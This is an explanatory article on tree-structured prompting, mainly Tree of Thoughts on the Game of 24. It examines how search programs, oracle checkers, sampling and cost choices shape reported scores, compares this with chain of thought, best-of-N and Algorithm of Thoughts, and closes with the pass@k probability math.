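# Tree-structured prompting and measured reasoning ability: what multi-prompt search adds to a language model's score

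## How tree-structured prompting works, and what its score measures

In tree-structured prompting, a program calls a language model many times on one problem. In some calls the model proposes partial solutions, and in others it rates how promising they look. The program extends the best ones until it has a finished answer. The best-known form is Tree of Thoughts (ToT), which Shunyu Yao and six colleagues introduced in May 2023. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, ToT solved 74% of puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4, against 4% when the same model wrote out its reasoning in one go. Researchers often report a result like this as a single benchmark score under the model's name. The score also depends on the prompts and the search program, and it is not obvious how much of it is due to the model.

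### Calls, samples and selectors

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its input, called the prompt, is usually a question, often with instructions or worked examples. From the prompt and its output so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. One run from prompt to finished response is a call. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the model in a search as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. The program running the search therefore has to put anything the model needs from earlier calls into the new prompt.

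Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature τ, the decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the decoder picks the most likely token almost every time. The official ToT code, Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, uses 0.7 in its example script. If only two tokens are possible and one has an 80% probability, a temperature of 0.7 raises that to about 88%. The choice is still partly random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one call and a wrong one on the next.

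In direct prompting the model answers straight away, whereas in chain of thought (CoT) it writes out its reasoning first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and large models then wrote similar steps for new questions. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) recount in *Framework of Thoughts* that an instruction to think step by step can replace the examples. Both methods use a single model call with no outside program steering it, so chain of thought is a natural single-prompt baseline for judging a search.

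According to Sharon, its weakness is that it explores only one path. A wrong early step stays in the text, and later steps build on it. A model can write a correction later, and models trained to reason at length often do, but nothing outside the model makes it go back.

The simplest remedy is to sample more than one answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42 and a researcher samples ten chains of thought, of which five end in 36, three in 42 and two in other numbers. A single sampled answer is right about 30% of the time. Self-consistency returns the most common answer, 36, which is wrong. Best-of-N (here N is ten) returns the answer that a selector ranks highest. The selector might be a second model, the same model under another prompt or a program that runs tests, and best-of-N succeeds here only if it selects one of the three correct chains. Pass@k is the chance that at least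 one of k sampled answers is correct. These ten samples count as a success for pass@10, but pass@10 doesn't include a way for a user to identify the correct answer among them.

### The four design choices in Tree of Thoughts

All the methods above compare only complete answers, whereas ToT compares unfinished ones. A researcher using ToT has to decide four things.

One design choice is the size of a thought, the stretch of text that the program treats as a single step. In the Game of 24, a thought is one line of arithmetic. In a creative-writing task that asks for four paragraphs ending in four given sentences, the intermediate thought is a plan for the whole passage. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of such methods by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the trade-off. Smaller steps allow finer guidance and give the search more precise feedback, but they make the tree larger,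 and searching it takes more computation. A state is the problem together with the thoughts written so far.

The researcher also chooses how the model generates thoughts. The program can sample them independently by sending the same prompt several times, or it can ask the model to propose a list of different next steps in one response. Yao and colleagues sampled whole plans for the writing task and had the model propose lists for the Game of 24, because independent samples of something as short as a line of arithmetic tend to repeat each other. Lists can also be repetitive. In an example from Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a community tutorial, GPT-4 proposed seven first steps for the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8, and four of them left the same three numbers, 1, 1 and 8. Sharon warns that models tend to fill such lists with a few likely ideas,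 often with less variety than independent samples would give.

The evaluator then scores partial or finished solutions. In ToT it is the same model with a different prompt. It can rate each state separately, or compare several states and vote for the best. Voting suits tasks like creative writing, where a plan is hard to grade in isolation. For the Game of 24, the model rates each state as "sure", "likely" or "impossible" to reach 24, and the program collects three ratings per state. The program then adds up 20 points for each "sure", 1 for each "likely" and 0.001 for each "impossible", weights labelled ad hoc in the official code.

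These verdicts are rough. In the tutorial's run, the state with 1, 2 and 8 left received 21.001 points, which means its three verdicts were "sure", "likely" and "impossible". That state can reach 24, since (1 + 2) × 8 = 24. In one of the prompt's own worked examples, two calculations with 5, 6 and 6 fail to reach 24 and the verdict is "likely", although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. The evaluator can be wrong sometimes as long as its verdicts are useful for ranking. Researchers can also replace it with a separately trained scoring model or an external tool such as a code interpreter. Sharon considers an external tool more reliable where a suitable one exists.

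The last choice is the search rule, which decides what state the program extends next.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search builds the tree one layer at a time. Its three parameters are the number of layers (the depth T), the number of candidate thoughts per state (k), and the number of states kept at each layer (the breadth b).

1. The program starts from a single state, the bare problem.
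2. For every state in the current layer it calls the model and obtains k candidate next thoughts. Each candidate, added to its parent state, makes a new state.
3. The evaluator scores every new state.
4. The program keeps the b states with the highest scores and discards the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has built T layers, then produces an answer from the best surviving state.

The evaluator scores at most k states in the first layer and bk in each later one, for a total of k + (T − 1)bk. Fricke and colleagues list the original settings for the Game of 24 as eight candidates (k) and five survivors (b). With three layers, that makes at most 88 states, while a search that discarded nothing would have to score 8 + 64 + 512 = 584. However, the search never returns to a discarded state. If the evaluator scores the only state that leads to a solution too low to keep, the search fails,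 even if the model would have handled the remaining steps well.

Depth-first search follows one line of reasoning as far as it can before trying another. The program generates candidates for the current state, picks one and has the evaluator score it. If the score reaches a threshold, the program moves on to that candidate's continuations. Otherwise it prunes the candidate, which means it never explores those continuations. When a state has no candidates left, the program backtracks to the parent state and tries the next candidate there. It stops at the first complete solution or when it runs out of permitted attempts. Yao and colleagues used this method for small crosswords. The Hugging Face tutorial applies it to the Game of 24 with a threshold of 3 points, the total from three "likely" verdicts.

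Later systems often use Monte Carlo tree search instead. It keeps running statistics on the results of trial continuations from each state, and divides the search between states with good results and states it has rarely explored.

### One search in the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets to make 24, using each number exactly once. The numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 are a convenient example, but this puzzle would be a poor test because the official ToT prompts include its solution among their worked examples.

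The program first inserts the four numbers into the proposing prompt, which shows eight possible next steps for a different puzzle. The model responds with a list of single operations, each followed by the numbers that remain. The program splits the list into lines and puts each line's remaining numbers into the valuing prompt. For each set of numbers, the model writes three separate responses, each with a little trial arithmetic and a verdict, and the program turns the verdicts into a score. With eight proposals, this first layer takes one proposing response and 24 valuing responses.

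The table shows how the layer might turn out. The verdicts are invented for illustration; the last column is plain arithmetic.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Verdicts | Score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, likely, likely | 22 | yes |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | no |
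| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | yes |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |

The program sorts the states and keeps the top five. One of them, with 9, 9 and 10 left, is a dead end that the evaluator ranked above a solvable state. The mistake only wastes some calls at a breadth of five, but at a breadth of four the search would have lost a working branch.

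The program sends five proposing prompts for the second layer, one for each surviving state. Given 4, 4 and 10, the model may propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. Given 3, 4 and 9, it may propose 9 − 3 = 6, which also leaves 4 and 6. The other two solvable states can reach the same pair in one step. The model rates 4 and 6 as "sure", and the program keeps them. A program that compares only the text of the states will treat these as four different states and can fill most of the next layer with copies of one position. Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem.

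In the third layer the model proposes 4 × 6 = 24. Since only 24 remains, the program switches to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with five solved puzzles, and appends the current puzzle and the three steps found so far. The model only has to combine these steps into one equation, and writes (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The program then uses another prompt to have the model judge whether this equation obeys the rules, and returns the equation with the highest score.

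A few lines of ordinary code can separately check whether that equation is correct. If the code runs once, after the search has returned its answer, it only grades the answer. If it runs during the search and the program continues until an answer passes, the search has an oracle checker, which is a selector or feedback signal based on whether an answer is correct. A system with an oracle checker can reject many wrong answers and keep searching, while a person who asks the model once gets only one attempt.

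### Three readings of a score

The division of labor in this example is fairly clear. The model supplied the arithmetic steps, the verdicts and the final equation. The program remembered the alternatives, tracked which numbers were left, chose what to extend and switched prompts at the right moment. The program around a model, which decides what the model has to answer, how often and with which tools, and which output counts, is the scaffold. A benchmark score may therefore describe any of the following:

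- The model's single answer: how often one call, with or without a chain of thought, gives a correct result.
- The model with sampling and a selector, as in self-consistency or best-of-N. This score depends on the number of samples and on how good the selector is.
- The whole system: the model, its prompts, the search rule with its depth and breadth, the evaluator and any checker. Change one of them and the score can move while the model stays the same.

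It is not always clear which of these a published figure reports. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a controlled comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks call for an AI agent working in a loop. It explains why this matters for rankings: if one team tests a model in its best scaffold and another team tests a rival model in a different one, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models. Forecasts that extrapolate from such scores have the same problem.

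Capability here means what a model can do under stated conditions, rather than what it did on one test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it similarly but more strictly, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share the same conditions. It warns against inferring capability from a benchmark total, which can hide several different patterns. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, whether by prompting, sampling, scaffolding, tools or fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration.

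A score is inflated, then, when it is correct for the whole system but a reader takes it as a measure of only part of that system. The 74% on the Game of 24 is GPT-4's success rate inside a particular search program. It becomes inflated when a reader takes it for the chance that GPT-4 solves such a puzzle when asked once. A plain label would prevent much of this misreading. *Position* (2025), which urges evaluators to base their tests on an explicit theory of capability, proposes an "Evaluation Card" on which they would first state what a higher score is supposed to mean.

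*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests testing a system without its scaffold to find out what the scaffold contributed, since labels don't show this. In its example, two systems both score 80% on recalling facts. One has the facts in the text it is reading, and falls to 20% without that text. The other uses a search tool, and still scores 65% without it. On this view, both scaffolds raise the score, but only the search tool extends an ability the model has.

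Removing the scaffold shows whether the score depended on it, but not what the scaffold supplied. GPT-4 would fail this test badly on the Game of 24, where its score drops from 74% with the tree to 4% with only a chain of thought. It seems too quick to judge the model on that basis, because the system that collapsed in the example had the answers in front of it, whereas the ToT program gives the model no information about how to solve the particular puzzle, and the model produces every arithmetic step.

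On this puzzle, the scaffold could have contributed much of the score. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 36 possible first steps. The same count gives at most 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences in all. An ordinary program can try them all in an instant without a language model. A scaffold that searched widely enough and had an oracle checker would therefore solve nearly every puzzle even if the model proposed steps at random, so a high score would be almost no evidence of the model's ability.

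Search can also reveal an ability that a single answer hides. In an example from the Hugging Face tutorial, GPT-4 was given the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8 with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and it reached 24 by using the 8 twice, which broke the rules. In separate calls that asked only for possible next steps, the same model listed 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 × 8 = 24. Given those three lines, it wrote a correct equation. This is weak evidence about success rates, because it is a single puzzle, the tutorial's writer picked out the useful lines by hand, and a second chain of thought might also have succeeded. Still, the model produced every step of the solution, and a tester who recorded only its first answer would have marked it as unable to solve the puzzle.

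A higher score under search isn't necessarily an error, and a test with too little search can understate a model's ability. *Frontier Lag* cites evidence from two organizations that test advanced AI models. Apollo Research observed that models that fail without examples, tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers elicit their abilities better. METR found that on certain agent tasks, elicitation made a much larger difference than moving from one version of a model to the next.

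## The Game of 24 experiments: scores, tokens and cost

The 4% and 74% scores on the Game of 24 come from a longer list of results that Yao and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results no longer show what current models can do. They are still useful because they include simpler methods that also sampled GPT-4 many times, and the scores of those methods give an idea of how much of the 70-point gain needed a tree.

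### The puzzles and the scores

The puzzles come from 4nums.com, a website that ranks 1,362 of them by how hard people find them. The study's code repository, *tree of thought llm* (Yao, 2023), includes the whole list. The easiest puzzle is 1, 1, 4 and 6, which 99.2% of players solved, typically in about four seconds. Only 20.7% solved the hardest, 2, 3, 5 and 12, typically in almost three and a half minutes. The study used the puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard, although 362 others rank harder. The first of the hundred is 4, 5, 6 and 10, and one solution is 5 × (10 − 4) − 6 = 24.

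For direct prompting and CoT, the prompt included five solved puzzles, and GPT-4 answered each test puzzle 100 times. The single-answer rate is the average share of correct responses. The best-of-100 rate is the share of puzzles with at least one correct response among the 100. It is much higher, but it assumes an oracle checker that can always identify a correct response. People quote it less often than the single-answer rate.

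| Method | Attempts per puzzle | Oracle checker | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | no | 7.3% |
| CoT | 1 | no | 4.0% |
| CoT with self-consistency | 100 | no | 9.0% |
| Direct prompting with refinement | up to 10 | yes | 27% |
| Direct prompting, best of 100 | 100 | yes | 33% |
| CoT, best of 100 | 100 | yes | 49% |
| ToT, breadth 1 | one search | no | 45% |
| ToT, breadth 5 | one search | unclear (see below) | 74% |

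In the refinement runs, the program asked GPT-4 to reconsider whenever its answer was wrong, so this method needed a checker too.

CoT scored lower than direct prompting on a single attempt but higher over a hundred. If both rates come from the same samples, direct prompting produced about 730 correct responses out of 10,000, all on 33 puzzles, or 22 per solved puzzle. CoT produced about 400 across 49 puzzles, or eight per solved puzzle. CoT's responses were less reliable but more varied, and variety helped more than reliability when a checker was available to identify correct responses.

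Yao and colleagues also found that about 60% of the CoT samples had already failed after the first step, because the three remaining numbers could no longer be combined to make 24. A tree search can catch this kind of error early.

### How much of the gain needed a tree

ToT at breadth 5 had a success rate 70 percentage points higher than a single chain of thought. Sampling 100 chains and checking them raised the single-chain rate by 45 points. By this reckoning, resampling with a checker accounts for 45 of the 70 points, leaving 25 for the tree and the hand-made decomposition that comes with it.

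The baseline's use of an oracle checker is a weak objection here because Yao's checker needs no answer key. Anyone who wanted to solve a puzzle in 2023 could have sampled GPT-4 a hundred times and run the same code on the results.

The split is only a rough guide, because the tree doesn't resample whole chains. The narrowest tree in the same table gives another way to divide the gain. With a breadth of 1, the program kept one state per layer, returned one answer without an oracle checker, and solved 45% of the puzzles. That accounts for 41 of the 70 points, and keeping five states instead of one accounts for the other 29. This one-state search also came within four points of a hundred chains with a checker. Extra attempts at the final answer can't easily explain that result, which suggests that asking for alternatives at each step and rating them did help GPT-4.

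People designed these steps for this puzzle. Fricke and colleagues list the need for task-specific prompts and structures as a limitation of ToT and of most methods like it. In the Game of 24, though, the CoT prompt shares some of the design, since it also shows three operations, each followed by the numbers left. The tree adds a separate prompt for every step, a list of eight sample moves, and the evaluator with its own worked examples. The published scores don't separate the effects of these additions, so the remaining 25 points can't be attributed to the search rule alone.

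Self-consistency is a natural comparison for ToT because it also uses many calls and needs no checker. It reached only 9.0%, but the Game of 24 is an unusually bad task for it. A majority vote works when correct chains agree, as they do on a math problem with one numerical answer. In the Game of 24 the answer is an equation, and a puzzle may have several correct ones. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the study's direct prompt gives (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), and its CoT prompt gives 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). Two chains that ended this way would both be right, but they would split the vote and could be outvoted by two chains that made the same mistake. Voting on the value of the equation wouldn't help either, because nearly every response gives that value as 24.

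A program could merge equations that differ only in form, but it would still have to find the correct one among a large majority of wrong ones. If the samples are the same, as assumed earlier, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct equation on about 40 puzzles where the vote picked a wrong one. The gap between 9% and 74% therefore mostly reflects how poorly voting suits this puzzle, and 49% is a much better baseline.

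### Does the 74% count five attempts?

At breadth 5, the search ends with up to five candidate answers. A user who wants one answer would take the candidate with the highest score, and the repository's short example prints only that one. The script for the full experiment instead checks all the kept candidates, then prints the average share that are correct and the share of puzzles with at least one correct candidate. Neither the script nor the accompanying notes show which of these figures is the 74%, and the script never computes the success rate of the top candidate alone.

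The second figure seems more likely, though the evidence is circumstantial. The best-of-100 baselines must use it. Both published breadth-5 results are also whole numbers of puzzles, which the second figure always is, while an average over five candidates would usually have a decimal.

If the reading is right, the 74% includes a small oracle checker that picks among five finished answers. The comparison with the best of 100 chains would still be fair, since that baseline also had a checker and had many more finished answers to choose from. The comparison with 4% would be less fair, because a single chain gets one attempt. This ambiguity doesn't affect the result at breadth 1, where there is only one candidate and the two figures are the same.

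The original experiment ran in a notebook and scored 74%. When Yao later reproduced it with the published code, the score was 69%. According to the notes, the difference comes from randomness in GPT-4's responses. A five-point difference is about what one would expect on 100 puzzles, where a score near 74% has a standard error of more than four points. Using the rerun's score instead of the original reduces the part of the gain left to attribute to the tree from 25 points to 20.

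### What the search cost

A hundred chains of thought are a reasonable baseline only if they cost about as much as the search. Yao and colleagues argued that they did because ToT generated 5.5k tokens per puzzle and 100 CoT samples generated 6.7k. Their cost table also lists input tokens and dollars. The last column below recalculates the cost from the listed tokens, using the GPT-4 prices in the study's code, $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens.

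| Method | Output tokens | Input tokens | Stated cost | Cost implied by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, best of 100 | 1.8k | 1.0k | $0.13 | $0.14 |
| CoT, best of 100 | 6.7k | 2.2k | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| ToT, breadth 5 | 5.5k | 1.4k | $0.74 | $0.37 |

The costs in the first two rows match the token prices, apart from rounding, but the stated cost in the ToT row is about twice what its listed tokens would cost. Its output tokens cost $0.33, which leaves $0.41 for input. At $0.03 per thousand, that pays for nearly 14k input tokens, about ten times the listed number. Most likely, the decimal point was misplaced and 14k was printed as 1.4k.

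This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Yao and colleagues have not made the correction themselves, but two other facts support it. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024), which compares ToT with a rival method, lists 13,900 input tokens for ToT on these puzzles. The number of prompts in the search also makes 1.4k implausible. Five states survive each layer, so the program sends one prompt for the first step and five for each of the next three, including the final equation, for a total of 16 before any evaluation. A total of 1.4k tokens would allow fewer than 90 per prompt, and the worked example in the proposing prompt is longer than that.

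ToT used about 14k input tokens, which brought its total to roughly 19k, more than twice the 100 chains' total of roughly 9k. It also cost 57% more. The claim that the budgets were close is therefore true only of output tokens.

The way the code counts input also affects the costs. It requests up to 20 responses at a time, and each request is billed for the prompt only once, so the bill for a hundred chains includes five copies of the prompt. If each chain had been a separate call, the prompts would have totaled 42,100 tokens by Sel and colleagues' count, and the baseline would have cost about $1.67. The tree saves much less this way, since it requests three verdicts at a time and only one list of proposals. Without any discount, it would have cost at most about $1.56. Which method looks cheaper thus depends partly on a billing rule, although the rule isn't arbitrary, because a server does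 less work when it processes a prompt once for 20 responses.

At the stated prices, $0.74 would have bought about 157 chains instead of 100. To match the tree search, the extra 57 chains would have had to solve another 25 puzzles, or 0.44 per chain. Going from one chain to a hundred added 45 puzzles, or 0.45 per chain. Extra samples tend to solve fewer and fewer new puzzles, so it is very unlikely that the next 57 would have kept up that rate. The difference in cost probably explains a few of the 25 points. A firmer estimate requires experiments with equal budgets, which other researchers ran later.

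### Changing the model inside the tree

Yao and colleagues also ran the search with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, in one or both of the model's two roles.

| Model that proposes steps | Model that evaluates them | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the evaluator lowered the score by 10 to 12 points, while replacing the proposer lowered it by 43 to 45, so the quality of the proposals mattered far more than the quality of the evaluations. This fits the earlier worked example, where a breadth of five kept the evaluator's mistake from affecting the result.

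The scores also indicate that the scaffold did not solve the puzzles by itself. All four rows use the same search program, but their scores range from 19% to 74%. Even random search can make some progress on a puzzle this small, but if the scaffold alone were responsible, the scores would have been much closer together. Single answers barely distinguish the two models. GPT-3.5 solved 6% with direct prompting and 3% with CoT, against 7.3% and 4.0% for GPT-4. Tree search revealed a large difference between them, so in this respect its score was more informative, even though it looks inflated.

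### Results on other tasks

The Game of 24 was the study's most favorable case. Yao and colleagues also tested a generic tree, with no task-specific prompts, on the math word problems in GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. GPT-4 wrote five strategies and voted for one, then wrote five solutions based on it and voted again. The score rose from 86% with CoT to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. With only 100 questions from each benchmark, either gain could be due to chance. GPT-4 already solved most of the math problems in a single attempt, and a search over reasoning steps can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. These tests also had no best-of-N or self-consistency baseline, so even a real gain might have come from sampling more answers.

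In the creative-writing task, GPT-4 graded the coherence of the passages from 1 to 10. ToT averaged 7.56, CoT 6.93 and direct prompting 6.19. Human readers who compared 100 pairs of passages preferred ToT in 41 and CoT in 21, and found the rest about equally coherent. A simpler method, asking GPT-4 to refine its direct answer repeatedly, raised the average grade from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above ToT. Refining ToT's passages raised their average to 7.91.

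In the crossword experiments, Yao and colleagues removed parts of the search to see what each contributed. The test had 20 puzzles, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. The program searched depth-first for up to 100 steps, filling in one word at a time. In the published code, it abandons a branch as soon as GPT-4 rates any remaining clue as impossible to fill, given the letters already in place.

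| Version | Words correct | Whole puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 14% | 0% |
| CoT | 15.6% | 1% |
| ToT | 60% | 20% |
| ToT, with an oracle choosing the best grid visited | 67.5% | 35% |
| ToT without pruning | 41.5% | 5% |
| ToT without backtracking | 20% | 5% |

Backtracking made the largest difference. Without it, most of the gain over CoT disappeared. The program still kept filling in the most promising word and could overwrite earlier ones, but it could not return to an earlier grid.

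Pruning helped on average, but it also discarded correct answers. The clues rely on rare and obsolete words. In the first puzzle, the answer to "An agendum; something to be done" is AGEND, which GPT-4 labeled a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the standard version couldn't solve within 100 steps. It returned only one of the four, because the program output the deepest grid it had explored and could not identify the correct one.

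The oracle row shows the same weakness in the standard version. The search reached the right grid in seven of the 20 puzzles but returned it in only four. The other three needed a better rule for choosing the output, and more searching would not have helped. With only 20 puzzles, however, each one moves the last column by five points.

### A search inside one response

Sel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could also solve these puzzles by conducting the search itself, without a program to guide it. Their method, Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), was first released in 2023 and uses one prompt and one response. The prompt contains five solved puzzles, as the CoT prompt does, but the solutions include failed attempts. To write these solutions, the researchers recorded the steps they had tried themselves before finding an answer, and put them into a uniform format.

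"Algorithm of Thoughts" (AoT) illustrates its method with the puzzle 1, 5, 10 and 11. An ordinary chain starts with 11 − 10 = 1, has no good way to continue, and ends in a false equation. With the AoT prompt, the model begins with 11 − 1, finds no solution and tries other first steps. The fifth is 11 + 1 = 12. From there it tries 12 + 10 and 12 − 10, rejects both, and then gets 12 × 10 = 120 and 120 ÷ 5 = 24. The model writes all of this as one continuous text, so its earlier failures remain in its context.

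Sel and colleagues tested AoT on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4. The costs in the table are their token counts multiplied by the 2023 prices.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Queries | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 4.0% | 1 | 421 | 46 | $0.02 |
| ToT, breadth 5 | 69% | 109.1 | 13,900 | 5,500 | $0.75 |
| AoT | 71% | 1 | 5,450 | 998 | $0.22 |

The difference between 69% and AoT's 71% is too small to be meaningful on 100 puzzles, but even a tie is remarkable given the number of queries. In seven of AoT's 29 failures, the model found a solution but either failed to write it as a proper equation or kept searching. Completing those by hand would raise the score to 78%. AoT also scored 68% with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 55% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each of which solved 6% with direct prompting.

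AoT counts as a single-prompt baseline, so the familiar 4% score badly understates what GPT-4 could do in one call in 2023. The AoT prompt gave the model a way to search but, like ToT, no information about the specific puzzle. It still required extra computation, part of which had moved into the response. The average AoT response was more than 20 times as long as a chain of thought.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on a weaker model. Sel and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 examples of the game. Its score rose from 3% to 12% when the examples were ordinary chains of thought, and to 63% when they included the search. The 63% is more than three times what Yao and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 with tree search. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this result doesn't measure what GPT-3.5 could already do, but it does show that a model of that size can learn to search for solutions to this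 puzzle in a single response.

### Newer models

Using a newer model in the original tree search has not raised the score. Fricke and colleagues reimplemented ToT in 2026 and ran it on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4. It solved 63%, and 66% after they tuned settings such as the number of proposals and survivors on 200 other puzzles. Each puzzle cost about 30 cents and took 13 minutes when the calls ran one after another, or 31 seconds when they ran in parallel. Reusing stored results across puzzles cut the cost to 16 cents, because the same sets of remaining numbers recur.

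Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are a more natural test because they can try steps and reject them without a special prompt. Early results were mixed. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of puzzles and 27% of a harder one. It made no arithmetic mistakes. Its usual error was to answer that a puzzle had no solution, although every puzzle had one. Three newer models did little better on the harder set in March 2025, and some got stuck in apparently endless reasoning.

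By June 2025 the best model had improved. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, reported 76% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek R1. They concluded that language models are good at carrying out known procedures and poor at searching by trial and error.

The test conditions weaken that conclusion. Each prompt contained 25 puzzles, so the model had to divide its effort among them, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 got one puzzle at a time. The puzzles were also different, which rules out a direct comparison with the 74%. Finally, the models were not allowed to write code, which would have let any of them try every combination. That restriction makes sense for a study of numerical intuition, but the results don't show how well the models could have solved the puzzles with their usual tools.

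There don't seem to be any published results on this game for 2026 models. Reasoning models have improved a lot since June 2025, so the scores above probably understate what current models can do in a single response.

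## The probability theory of repeated attempts and imperfect selection

A single chain of thought solved 4% of the Game of 24 puzzles, while the best of a hundred chains solved 49%, even though the model was equally good at each attempt. Basic probability shows how large such gains can get, when they stop, and how much of them a user can keep without an oracle checker.

### The chance of at least one success

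Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.04, this is 34% for ten attempts and 98.3% for a hundred.

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from n samples, of which c are correct. The obvious method is to use c/n in place of p, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased result. Their unbiased estimate for one problem is

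1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If three out of ten chains are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them miss all three correct chains. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 91.7%, while the obvious method gives 83.2%. The obvious method is too low on average because the pass@k curve flattens as p rises. Overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away.

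*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. Yao and colleagues had only 100 samples for k = 100, so each puzzle counted as either solved or unsolved. The resulting estimate is still correct on average but noisy for hard puzzles. For example, a puzzle with p = 0.01 would count as solved 63% of the time.

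Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For one small version of OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to write code, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes samples more varied, which makes a hundred of them more likely to include a correct one. Yao and colleagues used 0.7 for both, so either of their baselines might have scored higher at a different temperature.

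### Why the average success rate misleads

If every puzzle had p = 0.04, a hundred chains would have solved 98.3% of them instead of 49%. Separate calls with the same prompt are independent, so p probably varies greatly between puzzles.

For example, Codex solved three coding problems that Chen and colleagues used as illustrations with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, an average of 36%. With this average, the formula predicts a 99% success rate after ten attempts. But the problems' separate rates after ten attempts are almost 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%. Ten attempts are usually more than the easy problem requires and rarely enough for the hard one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) attributes this overestimate to the same flattening of the curve.

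Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similar gap on a larger scale. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The success rates measured for each problem implied only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

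The Game of 24 results fit a simple split between puzzles GPT-4 sometimes solves and puzzles it never solves. If it solved 49 of the puzzles about 8% of the time and never solved the other 51, its average would be 4% and its best-of-100 rate 49%. The real division is probably less sharp. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) models problem difficulty with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 0.22 and 5.3 also matches both scores, and gives about a third of the puzzles a success probability below 0.001.

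| Assumption about p | 1 chain | 100 chains | 157 chains | 1,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every puzzle | 4% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| About 8% for 49 puzzles, zero for 51 | 4% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Beta distribution | 4% | 49% | 54% | 69% |

The 157 chains would have cost as much as one tree search. Under the last two assumptions, the larger budget adds between zero and five solved puzzles, so it explains at most about a fifth of the tree's 25-point lead. Under the beta distribution, sampling would need roughly 2,200 chains to reach the tree's 74%. These figures are rough because many other distributions would fit the two scores and give different forecasts.

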